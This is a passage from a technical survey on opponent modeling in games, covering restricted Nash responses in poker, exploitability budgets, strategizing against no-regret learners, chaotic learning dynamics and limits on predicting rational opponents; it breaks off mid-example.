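Experiments with poker programs show how much a modeler can lose by optimizing without restraint. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) modeled seven programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em. They built each model from observed hands, typically 5 million, and computed a best response to it in a simplified version of the game. Each response then played the program it was meant to exploit, the other six, and an eighth that plays close to equilibrium. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

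The best responses won heavily against the programs they modeled and usually lost to the rest. The best response to A60, a weak program, won 2,170 millibets per hand against it but lost 701 per hand to a different weak program. None of the eight programs was designed to exploit the modeler, so these losses came only from facing the wrong opponent. Even when two programs differed only in how long the same algorithm had run, the best response to one earned 30 percent less against the other than that program's own best response did.

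### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. They give the example of a rival who releases a new version of a program, which might play 75 percent of hands just as the old version did and the rest in some unknown way. The method turns this uncertainty into a game:

1. Make two copies of the original game. In one copy, the opponent must follow the model. In the other, the opponent can play any strategy.
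2. Add a random move at the start that selects the first copy with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The opponent sees the result, but the modeler doesn't and has to use the same strategy in both copies.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the combined game. The modeler's part of it is the restricted Nash response.

At p = 0 the method gives ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it gives a best response to the model. In between, the free opponent knows that the modeler is trying to exploit the model. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that the free opponent's strategy will therefore usually differ from the equilibrium of the original game, so the method is not the same as responding to an average of the model and an equilibrium player.

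Let the gain be what the modeler earns against the model above the value of the game. The restricted response maximizes

p × gain − (1 − p) × exploitability.

No strategy with the same or lower exploitability has a higher gain against the model, because such a strategy would score higher on this formula. Varying p therefore traces out the frontier of best available combinations of gain and exploitability.

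The formula also limits how exploitable the restricted response can be. Equilibrium play scores at least zero on it, so the restricted response must too, and its exploitability is at most gain × p/(1 − p). *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) proves a version of this bound for programs that look only a few moves ahead.

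Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to solve by hand. The model that plays rock half the time has only three restricted responses, apart from ties at the boundaries.

| p | Restricted response | Gain against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle response achieves two-thirds of the maximum gain at a third of the exploitability. It still plays some rock because an opponent would punish paper with scissors, which rock beats. Simply mixing equilibrium play with always playing paper does worse, gaining only 0.08 at an exploitability of 0.33, half as much as the middle response.

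The example also shows that KL divergence is a poor guide to this kind of risk. The middle response is 0.46 nats from the equal mixture, as is a policy that plays paper 80 percent of the time and the other moves 10 percent each. Their gains against the model are nearly equal, at 0.17 and 0.18, but the second policy has an exploitability of 0.70, more than twice as high, so it can lose much more to an opponent who responds.

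A KL penalty can also prevent exploitation altogether. Caen and colleagues trained StratFormer to imitate both equilibrium play and best responses to its opponents. When they used KL divergence from the equilibrium strategy for the equilibrium part of the training, the average gain fell from 0.106 big blinds per hand to −0.004. KL divergence heavily penalizes actions that the equilibrium strategy never takes, including those that would exploit a weak opponent.

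### The shape of the frontier

In a zero-sum game, the frontier between gain and exploitability is concave, rising steeply at first and then leveling off, because a modeler can randomize between any two strategies on it. The mixture's gain is the average of the two gains, and its exploitability is at most the average of the two exploitabilities, so the frontier never dips below the straight line between those two strategies. This rules out jumps along the frontier, but the response can still change abruptly as p changes. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability triples as p passes 8/9.

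Johanson and colleagues plotted the frontiers for two of their poker programs and found both strongly concave. For each of the seven programs, they then chose a value of p that kept exploitability near 100 millibets per hand in the simplified game. The results below are for four of the seven, in millibets per hand.

| Program modeled | Best response: against that program | Best response: worst result against the others | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: worst result against the others |
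|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | 85 | −23 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −701 | 582 | −45 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −557 | 293 | −29 |
| S1399 | 118 | −109 | 112 | −24 |

In exchange for safety, the restricted responses gave up nearly three-quarters of the winnings against the two weakest programs, A60 and A80. They gave up only 5 percent against S1399, which plays close to equilibrium.

Later experiments used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, in which computers can calculate exploitability exactly. At p = 0.5, the bound allows exploitability as large as the gain, but Milec and colleagues found that the exploitability of their look-ahead method rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The method could also earn more than twice as much as the most profitable equilibrium strategy while its exploitability stayed close to zero. Its exploitability could exceed the gain only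 when it played opponents close to equilibrium using an imprecise estimate of the value of later positions.

These responses require a lot of computation in large games. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, reduce the computation by sampling only the relevant parts of the game. They report that the resulting strategies for Texas hold'em exploit opponents more than equilibrium play does.

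### When the model is also wrong

The frontier shows the gain against the model, but the real opponent may differ from the model even if it doesn't adapt. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this with an overly aggressive poker program called Orange. They modeled Orange from a million observed games and computed restricted responses to the model for a range of values of p. As p increased, the responses earned more against the model, but beyond a certain point they earned markedly less against Orange itself, as in ordinary overoptimization of a fixed target. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses both less profitable and more exploitable.

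A single value of p assigns the same confidence to every part of the model, even though a program watching an opponent sees the first bets of a hand constantly and some later situations hardly ever. Where there were no observations, the original method assumed that the opponent would always call. Data-biased responses instead set a separate probability for each situation. It is zero when there are no observations and rises with the number of observations n, for example as n/(n + 1).

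Where data are missing, the method therefore prepares for the worst possible opponent. Johanson and Bowling tried several rules for setting the probabilities. Trusting the model after a single observation still led to overfitting. Rules that required about 10 observations, or increased trust gradually, avoided overfitting even at the highest setting.

Data-biased responses thus remove much of the hump caused by errors in the model. But the probabilities depend only on how many observations the modeler has, and even many observations are little help in predicting what the opponent will do after seeing the modeler's new strategy. The modeler has to limit how exploitable that strategy is to protect against the opponent's reaction.

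### A budget for exploitability

One way to impose such a limit is to choose the strategy that earns the most against the model among those with exploitability below some ε. McCracken and Bowling proposed this in 2004 as the ε-safe best response, but it was too slow to compute for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Another approach lets the limit grow during a match. According to Milec and colleagues, Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player can safely exploit an opponent by tracking the profit from the opponent's mistakes and never risking more than that amount.

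*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes an agent that measures how exploitable each strategy is before playing it. The agent starts a match with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in 12 kinds of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the evidence clearly separates it from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data. At set points in the match, it computes a restricted response to this cautious model. It then calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win from the new strategy, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a limit, usually 0.15 chips per hand.

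Before testing the agent, Li and Huang calculated the frontier for several Leduc opponents using perfect models. Against an opponent that called far too often, the restricted response at p = 0.5 earned 46 percent of the gain of a full best response, with only 6 percent of the exploitability. For every opponent they plotted, exploitability stayed below 0.06 chips per hand when p was at most 0.3.

However, the frontiers differed substantially. A strategy could gain almost nothing against a mildly flawed opponent within the budget. The full best response to the mildest opponent was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison, at 3.01 chips per hand. When an opponent is nearly perfect, many actions are almost equally good, and a best response always plays whichever is very slightly better.

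They then ran 10 matches of 800 hands against each of 24 fixed opponents. The gains below are in chips per hand, averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between equilibrium play and a best response to the learned model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
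| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with a budget of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The coin flip and the budgeted method used the same learned model and earned about the same against these fixed opponents, but the coin flip was almost 14 times as exploitable. On a subset of six opponents, doubling the budget from 0.15 to 0.30 increased the gain by about 46 percent, from 0.160 to 0.234, as expected from a concave frontier.

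Li and Huang also tested the agent against opponents that adapt. One opponent calculated an exact best response every time the agent changed its strategy. With the budget, the agent's worst hand had an expected loss of 0.0633 chips, exactly the exploitability it had calculated for that strategy in advance. Without the budget, it lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand.

A second opponent displayed an obvious weakness, then switched to a best response once the agent began exploiting it. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. In the matches without the budget, the expected loss was 3.24 chips on some hands. A third opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before it began to deviate. The agent was slow to detect the change and kept to equilibrium play, but lost nothing by doing so.

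Against an exact best responder in a zero-sum game, a strategy's settled payoff depends only on the strategy and the rules of the game. The modeler can therefore predict the whole curve by calculating it before meeting the opponent, without fitting a formula and extrapolating it. The calculated losses matched the actual losses. In Leduc, checking one strategy took about 3 milliseconds.

This works because the game is small enough to search completely. Li and Huang leave reliable approximations for full-sized poker to future work, and their guarantee applies only to zero-sum games.

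### An attack on card-game agents

In larger games, researchers usually estimate exploitability by training an attacker. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) did this for Legends of Code and Magic, a collectible card game designed for AI competitions. The reigning champion, ByteRL, is a neural network that chooses its moves without looking ahead. To plan a whole turn, Rubin's agent samples possible sets of hidden cards for the opponent, simulates one reply for each set, and chooses the plan with the best average result.

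The attacker was a program trained by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of each agent for 250 rounds. By the end it won 90.1 percent of its games against ByteRL, 61.9 percent against the search agent with 16 sampled worlds and 69.3 percent against the one with 64. In direct play, one version of the search agent won 50.5 percent of its games against ByteRL. Rubin concludes that agents of nearly equal strength can differ by 28 percentage points in how often a learning attacker beats them.

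The comparison is loose because it involves two different versions. The version that drew even with ByteRL sampled 64 worlds and had no information about the opponent's deck, while the version behind the 28-point difference sampled 16 and knew the opponent's deck list. With 64 worlds, the difference from ByteRL is 21 points. Either difference is large enough to show that results against one fixed opponent poorly predict results against one who adapts.

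The search agent with 64 worlds was also about 7 points more exploitable than the one with 16. In Rubin's other tests, sampling more than 32 worlds did not make the agent stronger. These results could reflect overoptimization, in which extra search brings no benefit against ordinary opponents and creates weaknesses that an attacker can find. The difference in exploitability could also be due to chance, because Rubin trained only one attacker per agent. Two settings are also too few to show the shape of a curve.

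The agents under attack were also frozen, so the experiment does not show what would happen if both sides adapted. A trained attacker may not find the best response, so its win rate is a lower bound on a perfect attacker's. Rubin did not attack the strongest version of the agent, which samples up to 384 worlds, but expects it to be more exploitable.

### A separate frontier for each opponent

A defender of regular curves could reply that all this evidence fits a smooth relationship between gain and exploitability, which the modeler just has to remeasure for each opponent. Much of this is correct for zero-sum games, where the frontier is concave and has no jumps, and where the modeler can calculate exploitability exactly if the game is small. In some ways this is a firmer basis for prediction than the reward model curves, which are empirical fits.

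The gain is harder to predict, because it depends on the opponent's particular mistakes. Results from Caen and colleagues suggest that a simple property of the opponent, such as overall exploitability, is not enough to predict it. Across 12 opponents in Leduc hold'em, StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play ranged from −0.171 to 0.821 big blinds per hand. Three of the opponents had almost the same exploitability, 0.33 or 0.34, but the gains against them were 0.139, 0.071 and −0.021, with margins of error of 0.026 or less. These differences are too large to be noise, but they may partly reflect flaws in StratFormer rather than differences between the frontiers. A modeler who wants to predict actual results has to account for both.

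Proxy size predicted how the reward model curves changed, but these poker experiments have no variable that does the same across opponents, so Johanson and colleagues had to choose p separately for each program, and Li and Huang adjust it during the match.

Measuring each opponent separately takes a lot of data. Li and Huang estimate that confirming a shift in one action's frequency from 10 to 28 percent takes around 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match provides only tens for each kind of situation. In one set of 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and widespread, their agent found enough evidence to exploit 1 opponent after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made serious mistakes in a situation that seldom came up. A perfect best response would have earned at least 1.30 chips per hand against each of them, but the agent could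 not find a profitable response within 800 hands and earned nothing.

Much of the recent work also tests safety in a way that would miss counter-exploitation. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent that uses earlier hands to exploit its opponent. In Leduc, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the weak opponents it had trained on, but only 0.54 when the researchers hid the earlier hands. To check that the agent had not become vulnerable, they had it play against an equilibrium strategy, and it nearly broke even. Caen and colleagues used the same kind of test.

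An equilibrium strategy does not adapt to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player who always plays paper breaks even against it. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of performance against opponents who change their strategy, and Caen and colleagues leave such opponents to future work.

Even a perfectly measured frontier shows only the modeler's payoff if the opponent keeps following the model and its loss if the opponent responds perfectly. Most real opponents fall between these extremes and may move from one toward the other during a match. In a zero-sum game, the frontier limits the modeler's payoff as the opponent changes, but it does not predict how the opponent will change. In games like the leader's, where payoffs can jump, even a small change in policy can reduce the payoff far more than earlier measurements would suggest.

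## Opponents that learn during play

When an opponent takes time to learn, the modeler's payoff depends on when it exploits them as well as how hard.

### Delayed responses

Suppose the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time switches to a best response after n of T rounds. A modeler who always plays paper gains 0.25 points per round before the switch and loses 1 point per round after it, for a total of 0.25n − (T − n). The total is zero when n/T = 0.8.

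Any strategy that the modeler keeps for the whole match earns an average of

(n/T) × gain − (1 − n/T) × exploitability

per round. The restricted Nash response maximizes exactly this expression, with p equal to n/T, so a modeler who knows when the switch will come can use it to find the best constant strategy. When n/T is 0.8, playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third earns 0.07 points per round, while always playing paper earns nothing.

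In practice, when the opponent switches usually depends on what it has seen. Suppose it switches to scissors only after the modeler has played only paper for 60 rounds in a row. A modeler who plays paper from the start of a 100-round match gains 15 points and then loses 40, finishing 25 behind. A modeler who plays each move equally often for 40 rounds and then paper for 60 finishes 15 ahead. Both end up always playing paper, a policy 1.10 nats from equal play, so the final KL divergence does not determine the payoff.

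### Beating the Stackelberg value

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much a player can earn against an opponent who learns. They call the player the optimizer and assume the opponent is a no-regret learner, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy and letting the learner respond.

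Against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value if the match is long enough. It plays the Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly better for the learner than any other. Any other reply then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner chooses one shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the others always does at least as well.

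The optimizer can sometimes earn much more by changing its strategy during the match. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is much lower than another's. Many standard no-regret methods are mean-based. In the following version of their game, each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
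|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 points. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply by the learner gives the optimizer more than 0 on average.

Now suppose the match has 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds. Left would have earned the learner 5 points by then, Right 0 and Mid −500, so the learner plays Left and the optimizer earns nothing. The optimizer then switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead within about 5 rounds, but Mid takes all 500 remaining rounds to make up its deficit. In between, the learner plays Right, and the optimizer earns 2 points per round, for a total of about 990.

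If the optimizer plays Bottom first and Top second, Mid builds a 500-point lead that lasts until the end. The optimizer loses 2 points in nearly every round, or about 2,000 in total. Both plans use each action 500 times, so the optimizer's average policy is the same in both. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out that total payoffs in such games depend only on how often each pair of actions occurs. The order matters here because it changes the learner's replies.

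A learner that always picks the current leader is not a no-regret learner, but Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan earns close to 1 point per round against any mean-based learner. They replace the 0.01 with a small payoff that depends on how closely the learner follows the totals. A modeler who tested only constant strategies against such a learner would miss this plan, because no constant strategy earns more than 0 per round in the long run.

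### Why swap regret matters

In the first plan, the learner earns about 0 in total, and no single action would have earned it more, so it has no regret in the ordinary sense. But in the 495 or so rounds when it played Right, the optimizer was always playing Bottom, and Mid would have earned the learner 1 point each time. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing what the learner earned with what it would have earned by replacing every use of one action with another. Here the swap regret is about 495 points.

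The optimizer cannot average more than the Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner, whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. Each action the learner plays must be nearly a best response to the optimizer's average strategy in the rounds where the learner plays it, or the learner would have gained by swapping it for another. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most the optimizer can average when the learner best-responds, so the limit holds for each action's rounds and therefore for the whole match, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

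Deng and colleagues prove the same limit for every no-regret learner in two other cases. The first is constant-sum games, which include zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the modeler's average gain from any no-regret learner shrinks to zero, however accurate its opponent model is. The second is games where the learner has only two actions, because a no-regret learner then has no swap regret either. In the earlier leader-follower game, the leader can average close to 3.67 points per round against a no-regret follower, but no more.

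These limits may take a long time to apply. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the leader's payoff approaches the Stackelberg value very slowly. It also notes that games with private information or several turns require stronger conditions than no swap regret, so the basic theorem does not cover poker. A learner with a limited budget for the match cannot know whether to spend now or save for later, and it may be unable to guarantee low regret at all, according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026).

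### A smooth curve with a moving peak

In zero-sum games, the order of the modeler's moves makes no difference against an opponent that uses multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule. The rule chooses each action with probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(η × total payoff so far), where η is the learning rate. This is the same exponential tilt that described optimization against a fixed model, except that the tilt grows as the match goes on. The continuous-time version is called replicator dynamics.

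Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, prove that the best plan against replicator dynamics in a zero-sum game is a single constant strategy, which a computer can find efficiently. Let wᵢ be the learner's starting probability for action i, and let vᵢ be the modeler's average payoff against that action over the match. Integrating the modeler's payoff over time gives a total of

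−(1/η) log Σ wᵢ exp(−ηT vᵢ).

Only the modeler's average strategy appears in this formula. When ηT is small, the learner has barely moved, so the payoff per round is close to the frozen payoff. When ηT is large, the payoff per round is close to the settled payoff against a best responder. In between, the formula gives a smooth curve, without the corners that instant best responses produce.

Suppose the learner starts by playing rock half the time and has a learning rate of 0.01. Throughout the match, the modeler plays paper with probability t and otherwise plays the equal mixture.

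| Rounds | Best t | KL at best t (nats) | Total at best t | Total from always playing paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 4.4 | −10.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 4.4 | −861 |

For each match length, the total rises and then falls as t increases, as in ordinary overoptimization. However, the best t is proportional to 1/(ηT), and the KL divergence is about t² for small t, so the best divergence for a match ten times as long is roughly a hundredth as large. A modeler who found the best divergence in 35-round matches and used it for 1,000 rounds would lose hundreds of points. Predicting the peak is easy but requires knowing the learning rule, its rate and the length of the match.

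The gain is also small, since even the best mixture of all three moves earns only 5.7 points in total, however long the match. With separate rounds instead of continuous time, the order of moves matters again because the learner reacts one round late. Assos and colleagues show that this delay adds at most ηT/2 points when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If the learner starts with equal probabilities for three actions, no plan can beat the value of the game by more than log 3/η + ηT/2. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, this limit is 160 points, or 0.016 per round.

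### When the best plan is too hard to compute

Outside zero-sum games, finding the best plan can be intractable even for a modeler who knows the learner's rule exactly. In the same 2024 paper, Assos and colleagues studied fictitious play, a rule that best-responds to the whole history of play. They proved that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best total payoff in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof does not rule out an efficient algorithm that loses very little, since the hard cases require distinguishing a plan worth T points from plans worth at most T − 1.

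A year later, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, closed most of this gap for multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm falls short of the best plan in some games by an amount proportional to T, so the loss per round doesn't shrink in longer matches. The proof constructs games in which finding a good plan would solve a version of the traveling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The result holds even when the learner changes very slowly, with a learning rate as low as 1/T^0.99. The paper also lists cases with known efficient algorithms, including games with two actions per player, learners with small memories, and certain auctions and contracts.

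*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that can randomize in every round. It also confirms that zero-sum games remain easy. If the optimizer best-responds each round to the learner's current mixed strategy, it earns at least the value of the game, and the learner's regret limits how much more any other plan could earn.

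These are worst-case results about games that researchers constructed to encode hard puzzles, and payoffs in ordinary games may be much easier to predict. Still, they show that even with a perfect model of a learner, there may be no practical way to find the plan with the highest payoff, because each move changes the learner's later replies. With a perfect model of a fixed opponent, the modeler can just pick the plan with the highest modeled payoff.

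### Cycles and chaos

So far, only the opponent has been learning, and it has used a simple rule. If the modeler also keeps updating its strategy, play may never settle, and there may be no stable payoff to measure.

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) simulated two players who each had 50 possible moves and random payoffs. Both used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have fitted to people's behavior in experiments. Each player keeps a score for every move. In each round, the player shrinks the old scores by a fraction α and adds what each move would have earned on average against the other player's current strategy. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × score). When α = 0, old scores are kept in full and the rule is multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate.

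Some pairs of players settled on fixed strategies. Others cycled repeatedly or became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting strategies grew into large ones. In the most complex runs, a move could be extremely unlikely for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly become common. Payoffs also changed in bursts separated by quiet periods.

Learning was usually stable when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, and usually unstable when their payoffs were unrelated and they had long memories. Galla and Farmer suggest that a careful observer could predict simple cycles or mild chaos from past patterns. In the most complex cases, so many independent quantities vary at once that no reasonable amount of data would be enough to predict play.

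Stability is rarer in games with more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, simulated games with two, three, four and five players, who had 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively. For each setting, they tried 500 random starting points and checked how often play converged. They also calculated that when the number of actions is very large and payoffs are unrelated, learning settles only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. This threshold is 1.65 for two players and 3.30 for five.

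In this analysis, any memory loss made play stable in two-player zero-sum games, but with three or more players even zero-sum games could be chaotic. When the players' interests were aligned and their memories were long, play settled into an outcome that depended on where it began. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point. A modeler who fitted a trend to the early part of such a run would have no warning of the change.

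This behavior can also occur in small games. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, analyzed the same family of learning rules in games with two players and two actions each. Play can cycle or become mildly chaotic when the players' best responses form a cycle and the players adapt quickly. The best responses form a cycle in matching pennies, for example, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so one of them always wants to switch. Learning converged quickly in games where one action is clearly better, and it converged to one of several equilibria in games where the players want to coordinate.

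In all three studies, the players followed the same simple rule, and none of them explicitly modeled the other. Most of the simulations also let players respond to each other's exact probabilities instead of individual moves, although Pangallo and colleagues found similar behavior when they added randomness. The results therefore do not give the payoff curve of a modeler with a divergence budget, but they show that the kind of behavior can be predicted from a few parameters even when the path of play cannot.

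### Regular averages

A modeler may not need to predict each round if averages over many rounds are stable. They often are, but it depends on the game and on what the modeler averages.

The strongest result is for two-player zero-sum games. If both players are no-regret learners, their time-averaged strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, and the average payoff converges to the value of the game. Deng and colleagues note that in general games, the corresponding result gives only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by switching to a single fixed action. A game can have many such equilibria with very different payoffs, so the modeler cannot predict its payoff from this result alone.

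Researchers have proved more for congestion games, in which each player chooses between two roads and each road gets slower as its traffic increases. In *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018), Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues studied two players who both use multiplicative weights. Play usually moves away from the equilibrium, but if the players start with identical strategies, their strategy averaged over time still converges to it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues proved in *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2022) that in a large population of drivers, fast learning can produce chaos and forgetting can turn the chaos into alternation between two states.

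In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) examined which averages are predictable in the population version without memory loss. The average share of drivers on each road converges to the equilibrium share, even when the daily shares are chaotic. Each road's average cost also matches its equilibrium cost, because that cost is proportional to traffic. But the total cost to all drivers is not proportional to traffic, and its average is at least as high as the equilibrium total.

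In a simple example of their update rule, the two roads are equally good and the drivers learn fairly fast, with the parameter that combines population size and learning rate set to 10. The share of drivers on one road ends up alternating daily between 85.5 and 14.5 percent. The average share is 50 percent, as at equilibrium, but the average total cost is 50 percent higher because most drivers are always on the crowded road. A modeler's payoff similarly depends on which moves coincide, so average strategies alone are not enough to predict it outside zero-sum games.

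The long-run average can also depend on the starting point. Bielawski and colleagues describe a case where a cycle that repeats every four rounds coexists with one that repeats every six. Two runs with the same learning rule and the same game can then have different averages, depending on the initial traffic.

### Experiments with different kinds of opponents

*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) directly compares fixed and learning opponents. Its method, MBOM, starts with a neural network that predicts the opponent's actions from past play. It then simulates how the opponent would best respond to the modeler, trains a second prediction on those responses, and repeats this to get predictions at several levels of reasoning. During a match, it gives more weight to the levels whose predictions best match the opponent's recent actions.

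Yu and colleagues tested it in a football simulation where the modeler is a goalkeeper facing a single shooter. Some shooters were fixed. "Naive learners" kept training by reinforcement learning during play, and "reasoning learners" also predicted the goalkeeper's actions. The table gives the goalkeeper's win rates. PPO is an ordinary reinforcement learning method without an opponent model, and Meta-MAPG trains the modeler to anticipate how its actions affect the opponent's learning.

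| Method | Fixed shooter | Naive learner | Reasoning learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

When the researchers removed the simulated responses and kept only the basic prediction, the method did about as well as before against fixed opponents but worse against both kinds of learner. Accuracy against a fixed opponent was therefore a poor guide to performance against one that learns. Comparisons between the three kinds of shooter are less clear, because they may also differ in skill. MBOM did best against the reasoning learners, so more sophisticated opponents are not always harder to play against.

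Recent work has moved to language models. In *SOM* (2026), for example, a language model builds an explicit causal model of how the opponent makes decisions, then uses it to predict the opponent's next move. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested how well such predictions work in repeated hide-and-seek. Each player chooses one of two places. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and otherwise the hider does. A match has 50 rounds, so scores range from −50 to 50.

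One of their language models, which they had trained by reinforcement learning, had the following average scores over 20 matches in each role.

| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a winning choice and changes a losing one | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| Models another player's learning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The model almost completely exploited the simple rule, gained almost nothing from the opponent that modeled learning, and lost to another language model. Larger models did not reliably do better. Against the opponent that modeled learning, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1.

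Much of the difficulty seems to be working out the opponent's beliefs. On 54 recorded decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7 percent of the time when given only the history, and 96.3 percent of the time when Xie and colleagues also told it what the simulated opponent believed. The test covered only six matches, and the opponent's beliefs were exact numbers in a program, which no modeler could read from a person.

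These experiments compare kinds of opponent at a single level of optimization. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues varied a divergence budget, so their results can't show whether payoff against an opponent that learns follows a smooth curve.

### Limits on predicting a rational opponent

Even unlimited data may not produce an accurate model of an opponent who is also predicting the modeler. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers two players who discount future payoffs. Each starts with a belief about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game and plays optimally given that belief. For a large class of games, three requirements on these beliefs conflict:

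- Learnability: the players learn to predict each other whenever both use strategies that the beliefs allow for.
- Richness: the beliefs allow for a wide range of strategies, including simple variations on any strategy they already include.
- Consistency: the beliefs allow for the strategies that the players will actually find optimal.

Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the modeler's optimal strategy is a definite rule for choosing a move from the history of play. If the modeler's beliefs are consistent and rich, they allow for an opponent who uses the same rule to work out the modeler's next move and picks whatever beats it. The modeler loses every round against that opponent. It therefore cannot have learned to predict the opponent, because it would then have started to win.

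Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a related conclusion for players who are perfectly rational but unsure of each other's payoffs. Their examples are games like matching pennies, with small random changes made to the payoffs once, before play begins. Each player knows only their own payoffs. At equilibrium, both players must randomize. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only when the options are exactly equal in value, which the random changes make very unlikely. Whatever learning rules the players use, some of their predictions will keep being substantially wrong.

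Both theorems assume that the players optimize exactly, and they don't apply to every opponent that learns. For example, a program that follows multiplicative weights is completely predictable to a modeler who knows its learning rate and payoffs. A modeler who predicts poorly can also still avoid a poor score in a zero-sum game, since equilibrium play protects the modeler without any prediction. The theorems do rule out a general law that more observations always improve an opponent model, the way more comparisons improve an ideal reward model.

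## Measuring payoff when each test teaches the opponent

Gao and colleagues could score as many answers as they liked at each level of optimization, because scoring an answer did not change the gold model. A modeler can measure its payoff only by playing, and every game gives the opponent a chance to learn. For example, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against professionals, and between sessions it computed new responses to the bet sizes they had used most. A professional who tested a bet size one day could not assume that the result would still hold the next day.

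In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) work out what a player can still learn from tests that teach the opponent. The player can try out strategies in practice games, but must eventually stop and either commit to one for the next game or abstain.

### The stone game

Their example is a game for two, played with a pile of stones. Each side in turn removes one or two, and taking the last one wins the game. Anyone who has to move with a multiple of three stones left loses against perfect play. The opponent moves first and takes two of eight stones, which leaves six, so the player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake. The player has two strategies:

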